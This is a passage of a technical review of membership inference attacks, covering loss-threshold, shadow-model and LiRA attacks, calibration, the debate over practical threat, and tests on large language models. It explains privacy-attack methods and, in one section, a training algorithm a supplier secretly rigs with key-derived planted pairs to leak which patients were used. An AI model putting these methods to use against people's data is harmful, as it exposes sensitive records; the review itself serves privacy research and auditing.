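### One member among a hundred candidates

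On CIFAR-100, the loss-threshold attack's precision was 0.87 on a balanced test. Yeom and colleagues quoted more than 0.99 for the shadow-model attack, while Jebreel and colleagues use Shokri and colleagues' own figure of 0.97. The table shows how these values change as members become rarer.

| Attack on CIFAR-100 | Half are members | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
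| Shadow models, at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Shadow models, at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

If one in every hundred candidates is a member, about 93 of every 100 records that the loss-threshold attack flags are non-members. The shadow-model attack does much better, but only a quarter to half of the records it flags are members.

The reason is easier to see in odds. If 1 candidate in 100 is a member, the odds of membership are 1 to 99. A flag changes them as follows:

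odds after the flag = odds before × recall / false positive rate.

On CIFAR-100, the loss-threshold attack's recall is about seven times its false positive rate. If 1 candidate in 100 is a member, a flag raises the odds that a record is a member from 1 to 99 to about 7 to 99. A precision of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so recall would have to be 19 × 99 = 1,881 times the false positive rate. If 1 candidate in 10 is a member, it would have to be 19 × 9 = 171 times.

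An attacker can reach such a ratio while missing most members. Finding only 2% of members is enough if the attack wrongly flags no more than one non-member in about 94,000. A confident accusation therefore depends on how many members an attack can find at a very low false positive rate.

Before the attack flags a record, the odds that it was used depend on what the attacker already knows. An insurer that has learned that an applicant lives near the clinic and takes antiviral drugs starts from higher odds, so it can reach the same confidence with weaker evidence from the attack.

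### Choosing a threshold to suit the goal

An attacker can try to make false alarms rare by lowering the loss threshold. Jayaraman and colleagues do this with the procedure mentioned earlier, which uses a shadow model to find as many members as possible within a limit on false alarms. An attacker with a different goal can try many limits and keep the threshold with the highest precision or the largest membership advantage.

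The procedure could not achieve a false positive rate of 1% for the loss-threshold attack on the purchase-history network. On average, 959 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, because the network gave their true labels a probability indistinguishable from 1. No threshold can separate these records from members with the same loss, so the lowest possible false positive rate was about 10%. The lowest rate was 3% on the Texas hospital data and 33% on RCV1X, a collection of news articles in 52 classes.

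Jayaraman and colleagues then tested the attacks with up to ten non-members for every member. They added two attacks of their own:

- Merlin adds a little random noise to the record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises. Training tends to leave members near a local minimum of the loss, where most small changes make it higher.
- Morgan flags a record if its Merlin count is high and its loss lies between a lower and an upper limit.

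The table gives the highest precision of each attack, in percent.

| Data set | Non-members per member | Loss threshold | Shadow models | Merlin | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 93.4 | 98.0 |
| Purchase | 10 | 21.2 | 33.1 | 69.7 | 97.5 |
| RCV1X | 1 | 57.9 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| RCV1X | 10 | 12.2 | 67.3 | 74.3 | 93.0 |

When non-members outnumbered members ten to one, almost four in five of the purchase records that the loss-threshold attack flagged were false alarms, even with the best threshold. Morgan remained precise but had low recall. On the balanced purchase test, its advantage of 0.1% means that it found only about ten of the 10,000 members.

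Morgan's lower limit on loss is surprising because the loss-threshold attack treats the lowest losses as the best evidence of membership. On the purchase data, Morgan flagged no record with a loss below 0.000034. Jayaraman and colleagues reason that a loss this low is only weakly tied to membership, so excluding these records makes the remaining flags more reliable.

A separate loss threshold for each class also helped in some cases. On balanced tests, it raised the highest precision from 58% to 93% for RCV1X and from 76% to 92% for the Texas data, but only from 73.0% to 73.4% for the purchase data.

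### Easy records look like members

Some records are so typical that a model predicts them almost perfectly whether or not it trained on them, so a single loss threshold can't separate the members among them from the non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues demonstrate this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* with a CIFAR-10 network that had a test accuracy of 92%. The loss attack was about 60% accurate overall. Its strongest evidence of membership is a very low loss, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members. Every image in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member. At any false positive rate below 20%, the attack found no more members than random guessing would.

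To see how individual images differ, they trained 1,024 models on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training data and recorded the loss on each image with and without that image in training. The two sets of losses almost coincided for some images and hardly overlapped for others.

An invented example from the kidney clinic shows the effect on the attack:

| | Typical patient | Unusual patient |
|---|---|---|
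| Usual loss if the model did not train on the record | 0.02 | 2.50 |
| Usual loss if it did | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Loss under the clinic's model | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The typical patient's loss is 0.02 and the unusual patient's is 0.30, so any single threshold that flags the unusual patient also flags the typical one. But a model trained without either record would still give the typical patient a loss of 0.02, while it would give the unusual patient a loss far above 0.30. Only the unusual patient's loss is therefore good evidence of membership. Per-record calibration means comparing each record's loss with the loss it would get from models trained without it.

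### Why the best threshold differs from record to record

Sablayrolles and colleagues derived per-record calibration by assuming that training favours parameters with a low total loss. Under this assumption, the probability of ending with a given set of parameters is proportional to exp(−total training loss / T). The temperature T sets how random training is. When T is low, training almost always ends near the lowest possible loss.

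Suppose first that the attacker knows all the other training records and wonders only about one record, z. The best possible attack follows in five steps:

1. Consider all the models that training could produce from the other records alone, each with its own probability.
2. Adding z to the training data adds the model's loss on z to its total training loss. This multiplies the model's probability by exp(−loss on z / T). To make the probabilities add up to 1 again, divide by the average of this factor over the models from step 1.
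3. The target's parameters are therefore exp(−loss on z / T) / average times as likely if z was a member as if it was not.
4. Write the average as exp(−τ(z) / T). The number τ(z) is then a typical loss on z for models that never saw it, with extra weight on the models that do best.
5. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership are

odds after = odds before × exp((τ(z) − loss on z) / T).

An attacker who does not know the other records averages the resulting probability over the training sets that are possible.

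The formula is the earlier rule for updating odds, except that the factor now depends on the individual record instead of on the attack's average performance. A loss of exactly τ(z) leaves the odds unchanged, and each further reduction of T in the loss multiplies them by about 2.7. The model's parameters affect the result only through the loss on z, so Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that black-box access is enough.

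The formula also implies that an attacker may be unable to confidently identify an easy record as a member, however well the model has fitted it. If the odds of membership start at 1 to 99, reaching 95% certainty requires an exponent of at least ln 1,881, or about 7.5. If T were 0.1, the loss would have to be about 0.75 below τ(z). A record with a τ(z) of 0.5 could never meet this requirement, because its loss can't be negative.

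Suri and colleagues dispute the assumption about training, which fits a special procedure where the developer adds carefully chosen random noise and shrinks the training steps towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent keeps its steps fairly large and stops after a limited number of them. For this kind of training, they derive a best attack that uses the loss, the gradient of the loss on the record, and the curvature of the training loss around its minimum. An outsider can't see the last two. In simple settings, their attack based on this formula outperformed earlier attacks, including ones that train many reference models.

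Their derivation also has a weakness, because it assumes that removing the record would change neither the lowest training loss nor the curvature, which they expect to be true unless the record is an outlier. Membership inference exposes outliers most, so the formula is least reliable for the records where it would be most useful. Their challenge also does not restore confidence in the single threshold, since it concerns what an attacker with access to the parameters could add to the loss.

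### The likelihood-ratio attack

The value τ(z) can't be computed exactly, so an attacker has to estimate it or something like it. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained shadow models with and without each record and placed its threshold between the two groups of losses. Carlini and colleagues extended this idea in their likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which also takes into account how widely the losses in each group are spread. To test a record, the attacker proceeds as follows:

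1. Train many shadow models on random sets of data from the same population, so that half of them include the record and half do not.
2. Ask each shadow model for the probability p of the record's true label, and convert it to the score ln(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the scores from the models that trained on the record. Do the same for the models that did not. This gives two bell curves.
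4. Query the target model and convert its probability to a score in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "trained" curve at that score by the height of the "not trained" curve. Call the record a member if this likelihood ratio is above a threshold.

Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 6 if the record was used in training and 2 if it wasn't. If the target gives the true label a probability of 0.996, the score is 5.5. At that score, the first curve is about 400 times as high as the second. If 1 candidate in 100 is a member, the odds of membership rise from 1:99 to about 4:1, a probability of 80%. This calculation relies on the curves being accurate far from their centres, where there are few scores to check them against. Carlini and colleagues therefore judge the attack by the false positive rates they measure.

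The full attack used 256 shadow models for each CIFAR data set. An attacker can reuse the same models for every record by training each on a random half of a large data set, with the halves chosen so that every record is in exactly half of them. An offline version needs less computation. It uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusually high the target model's score is compared with theirs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack with the same number of models.

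### Similar accuracy, very different confidence

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether an attack can confidently identify anyone whose record was used. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks that are both right 50.05% of the time. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, while the other has the same 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Only the first can determine with confidence whether a particular person's record was used, and only for users in that 0.1%.

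Their comparison of real attacks shows the same problem. Each target model was trained on 25,000 images. The table gives each attack's accuracy on balanced tests and its recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, both in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 recall | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
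| Shadow models with a classifier (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6 | 0.3 | 74.5 | 1.6 |
| Thresholds per class (Song and Mittal) | 59.5 | 0.1 | 77.3 | 1.4 |
| Thresholds per record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 56.3 | 1.7 | 69.1 | 7.4 |
| LiRA | 63.8 | 8.4 | 82.6 | 27.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the loss-threshold and shadow-model attacks were both about 59.5% accurate, and LiRA was only about four points more accurate. But with 25 false alarms among 25,000 non-members, LiRA found about 2,100 members, the shadow-model attack about 75, and the loss-threshold attack practically none. The per-record thresholds of Sablayrolles and colleagues had the lowest accuracy in the table but the second-highest recall at that false-alarm rate.

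Carlini and colleagues also added LiRA's components to the loss attack one at a time. With one threshold for all images, rescaling the loss and querying shifted and mirrored copies of each image raised recall on CIFAR-10 only from 0.0% to 0.1%. Giving each image its own threshold instead raised it to 1.7%. The other components then helped much more. Rescaling and the bell curves brought recall to 5.6%, and also querying the shifted and mirrored copies brought it to 8.4%.

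Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's results do not justify a confident accusation when members are rare. If 1 candidate in 100 is a member, precision is about 46% on CIFAR-10, where recall is 84 times the false positive rate, and about 74% on CIFAR-100. To raise precision, the attacker has to settle for finding fewer members. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of the CIFAR-10 members and 11.2% of the CIFAR-100 members, with precision of about 96% and 99% at the same 1-in-100 share. These last figures rest on very little data, because a rate of 0.001% amounts to two or three false alarms among the 250,000 non-members in Carlini and colleagues' ten runs of each attack.

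LiRA tends to expose unusual records. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10's training data and measured how far apart the two bell curves were for each image. The distance was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, larger for images from a different collection, and much larger for images with randomly chosen labels. An attacker could therefore say little about a typical image, but could often tell whether the model had trained on a mislabelled one.

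The attacker also needs suitable data. LiRA worked equally well when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the target's, but it found fewer members when that data came from a different source.

### Fixing the false positive rate in advance

Carlini and colleagues chose each threshold by finding the one that gave the desired false positive rate on the test records. A real attacker must choose a threshold before seeing those results. Ye, Maddi and colleagues make this criticism of both this attack and Yeom and colleagues' attack in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*.

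Their own four attacks fix the false positive rate in advance by using a percentile of non-members' losses as the threshold. They differ in which losses the attacker collects:

- Attack S uses shadow models' losses on other records with the same label, so the threshold depends only on the class.
- Attack P uses the target model's own losses on records from the general population. It needs no extra models, but every record gets the same threshold.
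- Attack R uses the losses that many reference models, trained without the record, give to that very record.
- Attack D also uses losses on that record, but from models that imitate the target. The attacker trains them on population records that the target itself has labelled.

For a false positive rate of 5%, an attacker using attack R could train 100 reference models without the record and set the threshold so that five of their losses on the record fall below it. If the target model's loss on the record is below the threshold, the attacker calls the record a member.

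This false-alarm rate means something different from the one in most experiments. Ye and colleagues distinguish a game in which the referee draws a new record each time from one in which the record stays the same and only the training set changes. An attack with few false alarms on average may still be repeatedly wrong about one person. Attack R limits the false-alarm rate for the person in question, which is the rate someone accusing that person needs to know.

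With N reference models, attack R can't reach a false positive rate below 1/N, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A rate of 0.1% therefore takes at least 1,000 models, and 0.001% takes 100,000. LiRA avoids this limit by assuming a bell curve and setting its threshold from the curve's tail, so the threshold is only as good as the assumption about the tail. Carlini and colleagues say that LiRA can match attack R with 400 times fewer models.

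### Calibration without many extra models

Training hundreds of shadow models is impractical when the target is very large. Jebreel and colleagues describe two ways to calibrate the attack with less computation. In quantile regression, the attacker queries the target with known non-members and trains one extra model to predict, from a record's content, a confidence level that only a chosen share of similar non-members would exceed. The attacker classifies a record as a member if the target's confidence is above that level. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the method found 27.7% of members on ImageNet but only 0.18% on CIFAR-10. The other method, RMIA, compares the evidence about a record with the evidence about randomly chosen other records. It needs one to four reference models. RMIA's developers report that LiRA does little better than guessing with that few.

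*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) changes one step of offline LiRA so that the attacker trains no extra models. The attacker uses the target model to score many similar images, called neighbours, that it did not train on, rather than scoring one image with many shadow models. The mean and spread of the neighbours' scores replace those of the shadow models' scores. The neighbours can be test images of the same class or variations of the original made with an image generator.

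The neighbours have to be at the right distance from the original image. Neighbours that are too different don't show how hard the original is. If they are too similar and the original is a member, the model's memory of it also raises their scores, which shrinks the difference the attacker is looking for. Rita and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the distance for each image in advance. They got better results by scoring the neighbours on an early version of the target, saved before it memorised individual images.

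The table gives recall, in percent, at a false positive rate of 0.1% for undefended models. CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Data set | Earlier method without calibration | Generated neighbours and early version | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.4 | 85.0 | 97.0 |
| CINIC-10 | 22.9 | 79.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.7 |

These rates are far higher than LiRA's 8.4% in the original paper because Rita and colleagues deliberately mislabelled all 500 test images. A model has a high loss on a mislabelled image unless it has memorised that image. This probably also explains why a method without calibration works so well here. When there are no easy non-members, a single threshold mistakes few non-members for members.

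The results therefore show that neighbours can replace most of what shadow models contribute on highly exposed records, but not how well this works on ordinary ones. An outside attacker would also have to work without the early version of the target, since usually only the developer has it.

### Is this a threat in practice?

Jebreel and colleagues argue in their March 2026 review that even the strongest attacks pose little danger. They set five conditions for a genuine threat. One concerns the training data, which must be such that membership reveals something sensitive beyond doubt. The other four concern the attack:

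- The target must not overfit by more than their limit of 10 percentage points.
- The target's test accuracy must be within 5% of the best known result for the task.
- The attack must reach their precision threshold of 95% at a base rate of 10%.
- The attack must be affordable.

They checked 13 published attacks in 61 combinations of attack and data set. Only 16 of the 61 met the condition on precision. Of the 50 combinations where the target's test accuracy was known, 12 had a competitive target. No attack met all four conditions. LiRA was precise enough on four of its five data sets, but it required too much computation, and its CIFAR-10 target was 90% accurate when the best known result was 99.5%.

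The review makes a strong case that published success rates come mostly from models nobody would deploy. Its finding that no attack passes is weaker, for three reasons. In 24 of the 61 combinations, the original papers did not report enough to judge overfitting, so those attacks failed for lack of evidence. The review also rates the computation required as high whenever an attack needs two or more extra models, whatever their size. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR model in six minutes, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours, which a determined attacker could easily manage. Finally, the condition on accuracy suits well-known benchmarks better than the HIV clinic. A clinic with a few hundred patients has no published accuracy record to match, and may well use a model that overfits because it has nothing better.

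Jebreel and colleagues also object that attacks flag different records when the developer retrains the target with small changes. This matters to anyone who wants a stable list of vulnerable people, but it is less reassuring to a person whom an attacker correctly identifies from the one model that the developer released. An attack that flags a member in some versions of the model and misses the same member in others has low recall, but the records it flags may still be members.

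Researchers who develop these attacks use a different standard of success. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it can reliably violate the privacy of even a few people in a sensitive data set. In an October 2026 overview, Gaucher and colleagues credit Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea with the 2020 finding that some people are far easier to detect than others, so an audit should measure the risk to the most detectable person rather than a random one.

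Gaucher and colleagues also prove that exposure is unavoidable in some settings. Suppose a study measures d characteristics of n people, each characteristic follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the study publishes an estimate of each characteristic's average. If d is larger than n and the typical error of the estimates is much smaller than √d / n, an attacker who knows the true population averages can very probably identify at least one participant, with a false positive rate of at most 1/(2n). This holds however the study computed its estimates. For 100 people and 10,000 genetic markers, ordinary averages would have a typical error of 0.1, well below the √d / n value of 1.

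The theorem applies to published averages, not classifiers. Even its low false positive rate, 0.5% for 100 participants, could mean about 50 false alarms among 9,900 outsiders.

The two sides agree more about what membership inference is good for. Suri and colleagues grant that in most situations membership alone is not a serious privacy risk, and that researchers mainly use it as a proxy for worse leaks. Jebreel and colleagues reply that relying on a poor measure of real threats can lead developers to adopt defences that make their models less accurate, and in medicine losing even one percentage point of accuracy can do harm. They recommend checking first whether the training data could reveal anything sensitive. The HIV clinic's data plainly could, and the clinic can use it to train its own shadow models and find out which of its patients stand out.

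## Does it work on models that hardly overfit, including large language models?

Most of the successful attacks described so far targeted models with a large generalisation gap. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough for a model to leak membership, but they also showed that a model can leak without overfitting, so avoiding overfitting does not guarantee protection.

Overfitting is enough to leak membership, because the correctness attack's advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. Any classifier with a gap gives something away, even to an attacker who sees only predicted labels, although a gap of two percentage points gives an advantage of only 0.02. "Privacy Risk in Machine Learning" also shows that leakage doesn't require much overfitting, using a single model designed to leak while barely overfitting.

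### A training algorithm that leaks on purpose

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier with software from a supplier who secretly wants to know which patients are in the data. The supplier shares a few keys with an attacker. Each key defines two functions whose results look random: one turns a record into a meaningless input, and the other turns it into an arbitrary label. The scheme then works as follows:

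1. For every training record and every key, the software computes the meaningless input and the arbitrary label, and adds this pair to the training data.
2. The software trains the model on the enlarged data in the usual way, so the model learns the planted pairs along with the real records.
3. To test a record, the attacker computes its meaningless inputs, one for each key, and submits them to the model.
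4. If the model answers with the matching arbitrary label every time, the attacker calls the record a member.

For a non-member, the model wasn't trained on the planted pairs, so it can match their labels only by chance. With ten possible labels and three keys, it matches all three about once in 1,000 times.

Yeom and colleagues tried this with three keys on convolutional networks. With large enough networks, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.98 on CIFAR-100. The planted pairs lowered the models' accuracy by 0.014 on MNIST, 0.047 on CIFAR-10 and 0.031 on CIFAR-100. The larger MNIST networks had an accuracy gap below 0.02, so the correctness attack would have had almost no advantage on them.

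The formal proof uses a different model, which checks whether an input was planted and, if not, answers exactly as an honestly trained model would. Its behaviour on ordinary records is therefore almost unchanged. The attacker's advantage is below 1 only because some matches occur by chance and there is a small chance that a fresh record is already in the training set.

This shows that a small generalisation gap does not guarantee privacy, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training, in which nobody plants anything. The subverted model memorises the planted pairs, but the usual gap does not reflect this because ordinary test data contain no planted inputs. The loss-threshold attack would also fail to detect the memorisation, since it submits only the record itself to the model.

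### Equal accuracy, unequal loss

An honestly trained model can also leak without an accuracy gap. Suppose a model classifies all of these eight records correctly (the numbers are invented):

| | Probabilities of the true labels | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.82 | 100% | 0.06 |
| Four non-members | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 100% | 0.30 |

The correctness attack labels all eight records as members, so its advantage is 0. A developer who checks only accuracy would conclude that this model does not overfit. The loss-threshold attack, which requires a probability above 0.94, flags three of the members and none of the non-members, for an advantage of 0.75.

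The gap in average loss can also be small even when some members are easy to identify. Suppose one training record in 1,000 has a wrong label, and training on such a record cuts its loss from 5 to 0.1. If the loss on all other records stays the same, the gap in average loss is about 0.005. Yet an attacker who knows what loss to expect without training can easily identify the mislabelled members.

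### Models trained to resist tampering

Changing an image's pixels so slightly that people don't notice can often make a classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training defends against this by searching for harmful changes to each training image and training the model to give the right label anyway. This tends to move the decision boundary away from the training images, but new images may not end up as far from it.

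In the 2020 journal version of their paper, Yeom and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit the difference with a stricter correctness attack. It calls an image a member only if the model still classifies it correctly after the most harmful small change the attacker can find. Its advantage is the gap between the model's accuracy on altered training images and on altered new ones. Suppose a model classifies 99% of training images and 90% of new ones correctly, but only 95% and 60% after the worst small change. The ordinary correctness attack then has an advantage of 0.09 and the stricter one 0.35.

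A second attack measures how far each image is from the nearest decision boundary and passes the distances to a simple classifier, which the attacker trains using one shadow model. On many models trained on LFW, a set of face photographs, the attack had an advantage of about 0.8, so it was right about 90% of the time.

Adversarial training did not always increase the leak. On CIFAR-100, the stricter correctness attack was no better than the ordinary one and sometimes worse, because the models had not become robust even on their training images. Both new attacks also need more than black-box access, since they use the model's gradients to search for the harmful changes. But Yeom and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Song and colleagues that found a similar leak using the robust model's confidence, which is closer to what a loss threshold uses.

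### Image models that generalise well

Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *SoK*, tested attacks on models trained to generalise. They gave the attacker a great deal of help by training its classifier on the target model's confidence scores for the target's own training and test images, labelled as members or non-members. On ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier was right about 50% of the time with most training settings and 54.5% at best.

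Their VGG-11 network had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 92.4%. The attack classifier was right 55.4% of the time on average against this network, with a maximum of 58%. Judging by the network's accuracies, the correctness attack would have scored 53.8%, so the confidence scores added little.

These results probably understate how well a loss threshold could work, because the attack classifier did not receive the true labels. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos leave out the loss-threshold attack because, they say, users of a medical model, for example, may not have access to its loss function. Ordinary cross-entropy would work in its place, however. In their review of earlier work, every black-box attack with moderate or high success on well-generalising models used the true label.

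Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos also describe an attack by Long and colleagues that targets only unusually vulnerable records in models that generalise well. It found just one such record in MNIST and seven in the Adult census data.

In April 2026, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban examined the link between overfitting and membership inference on a larger scale in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*. They trained more than 1,000 ResNet-18 networks in different ways on similar sets of CIFAR images, and attacked them with LiRA, which calibrates the loss for each record. They did not run the loss-threshold attack. The table shows some of their models, with figures in percent and the gap in percentage points.

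| How the model was trained | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | LiRA's recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 100 | 76.6 | 23.5 | 19.56 |
| With mirrored images | 98.8 | 72.6 | 26.2 | 4.52 |
| With cropped images | 95.8 | 84.3 | 11.5 | 0.73 |
| With several kinds of altered images | 94.9 | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.18 |
| Early checkpoint of one model | 86.0 | 68.3 | 17.7 | 0.16 |

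Across all the models, LiRA found more members when the accuracy gap was larger, but the gap is only a rough guide. Among models with the same gap, recall varied by up to a factor of ten and tended to be higher for models with better test accuracy. The model trained with mirrored images had the largest gap in the table, but LiRA found less than a quarter as many of its members as it did for the model trained only on original images.

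The early checkpoint shows that average accuracy and recall at a low false positive rate can suggest very different levels of leakage. With a gap of 17.7 points, the correctness attack would be right about 59% of the time, but LiRA's recall is 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% that guessing would give.

Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that models with similar train-test gaps could differ a hundredfold in how many members LiRA exposed. Rahmani and colleagues suspect those models had different training sets, some with more vulnerable records than others.

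*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* also reports that LiRA loses most of its advantage on well-regularised models. Its scores still help show which records are more likely to be members, even where they can no longer identify a particular record as a member with confidence.

### The loss of a text

Large language models put these findings to a harder test, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of text and usually show them each text only about once. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard definition of the loss: the cross-entropy on each token, averaged over the whole text. For a text of T tokens,

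loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln(probability of each token, given the tokens before it).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.50. Their losses are 4.61, 0.11, 1.61 and 0.69, and the average is 1.75. The attacker needs no separate label because the text contains the right answers. However, the attacker does need access to the probability the model gives every token in a submitted text. As with classifiers, the attacker guesses that a text is a member if its average loss is low enough.

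Papers on language models usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which for this attack is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not depend on a threshold. If a lower loss is always stronger evidence of membership, no threshold can have an accuracy above the AUC on a test where half the examples are members. In that case, an AUC of 0.52 means an accuracy of at most 52%.

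### Results on pretrained models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran the first broad test on the Pythia models, which are public language models trained on the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, so both came from the same sources and period.

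The table shows the AUC of the loss attack on a small and a large Pythia model. The last column shows the AUC for an attack that subtracts a second language model's loss on the same text, a rough form of per-record calibration.

| Source of text | Loss, 160 million parameters | Loss, 12 billion parameters | Loss minus second model's loss, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.504 | 0.516 | 0.579 |
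| Web pages | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.582 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.559 |
| Research preprints | 0.507 | 0.527 | 0.555 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.492 | 0.518 | 0.565 |
| GitHub code | 0.638 | 0.678 | 0.559 |
| The whole Pile | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.558 |

None of the five attacks tested had an AUC above 0.6 on any source in the Pile except GitHub code. Larger models leaked slightly more, but even at 12 billion parameters, the loss attack on the whole Pile was close to random guessing.

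*CheckMIABench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, confirms this. It uses a cleaned split of the Pile and first checks that classifiers without access to the model can't tell members from non-members. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the loss attack's AUC was between 0.506 and 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 0.6% to 0.7% of members, less than the 1% expected from random guessing. None of the other attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 either.

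### Why one pass leaves so little

Classifiers are usually trained on each record many times, but a language model trained in a single pass over a huge corpus is updated on each text only once, and then on billions of other tokens. Training on a text therefore lowers its loss only slightly compared with how much loss varies between texts. A nursery rhyme, for example, is much easier to predict than a list of serial numbers, whether or not the model was trained on it.

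These differences can hide the drop almost completely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the losses of members and non-members both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5. If training lowers the average loss on members by 0.02, the AUC is only 0.51. A drop of 0.2 would raise it only to 0.61.

Duan and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They attacked models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of passes over the same kind of text, and the attacks worked better with more passes. They also attacked Pythia models saved at different points in training. These attacks generally improved quickly over the first few thousand steps, then gradually got worse as the models saw more data. They suggest that a model overfits more easily early on, when it has seen little text for its size.

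Texts also overlap, which makes it less clear what counts as a non-member. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in non-member biomedical papers also appeared in the training data, as did 77% of those in non-member GitHub code. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that what counts as a member is also unclear, because a slightly reworded member may reveal the same sensitive information although it no longer matches the training text.

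Attacks tend to miss such near-copies. When Duan and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen token in each member with another random one, the loss attack flagged practically none of the altered texts at a threshold set to give few false alarms. This is correct by the usual definition, since the altered texts were not in the training data, but a one-word change would matter little to someone worried about a leaked business plan.

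### Is the attack too weak, or is there nothing to find?

These results could mean either that the models leak very little or that the attacks are too crude to detect what they leak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran LiRA on language models to find out which. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 of them as reference models for each attack.

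LiRA clearly beat guessing, so an attacker can infer something about membership even after a single pass over the training data. But when Hayes and colleagues trained the models in a typical way, with one pass and about 20 tokens of text per parameter, LiRA's AUC never reached 0.7. It was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and only 0.553 for the largest. The researchers had expected roughly the same result at every size and could not fully explain the variation.

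LiRA's AUC was clearly higher when a model was trained on the same text more than once. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full data set and 0.744 after two passes over half the data, although the total amount of training text was the same. For a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. Recall at very low false positive rates did not improve in the same way, and was sometimes lower after the later passes.

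Texts were easier to detect if they were longer or if the model saw them later in training. Many predictions were still close to a coin toss and could change with the order of the training data. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data actually were. If only one text in 100 were a member, about 2% of the texts rated that highly would be members.

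Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the model would reproduce the members that LiRA had correctly identified among those 1,000 texts. An attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one. For these models, membership inference was therefore a poor indicator of whether training text could be extracted, the more serious leak that researchers often use it to detect.

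The models in this experiment were far smaller than today's leading commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. An outsider could not afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model. They could afford the plain loss attack, but it revealed almost nothing about membership when used on the public models above.

### When members are older than non-members

Some papers have reported much better results on pretrained models, with an AUC of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that many of these tests counted texts from before the model's training cutoff date as members and texts written after it as non-members. This is convenient when a developer doesn't publish the training data, because a model can't have trained on a text that did not yet exist.

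Members and non-members from different periods differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. An attacker could label every article that mentions a recent election a non-member and often be right without using the model. Taking the two groups from different periods therefore breaks the membership game's rule that they must come from the same population.

Duan and colleagues measured the effect on Wikipedia. They kept the members, from before March 2020, but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. They used the same model and attacks.

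| Attack on the model with 12 billion parameters | AUC, same period | AUC, newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss minus second model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |

On average, 14% of the newer articles' seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data, compared with 39% for the original non-members. The newer articles were harder for the model to predict, and their higher loss reflected this difference in text rather than membership. Duan and colleagues produced a similar effect without changing the dates by keeping only non-members that shared few sequences with the training data. On biomedical papers, this raised the loss attack's AUC from 0.506 to 0.780.

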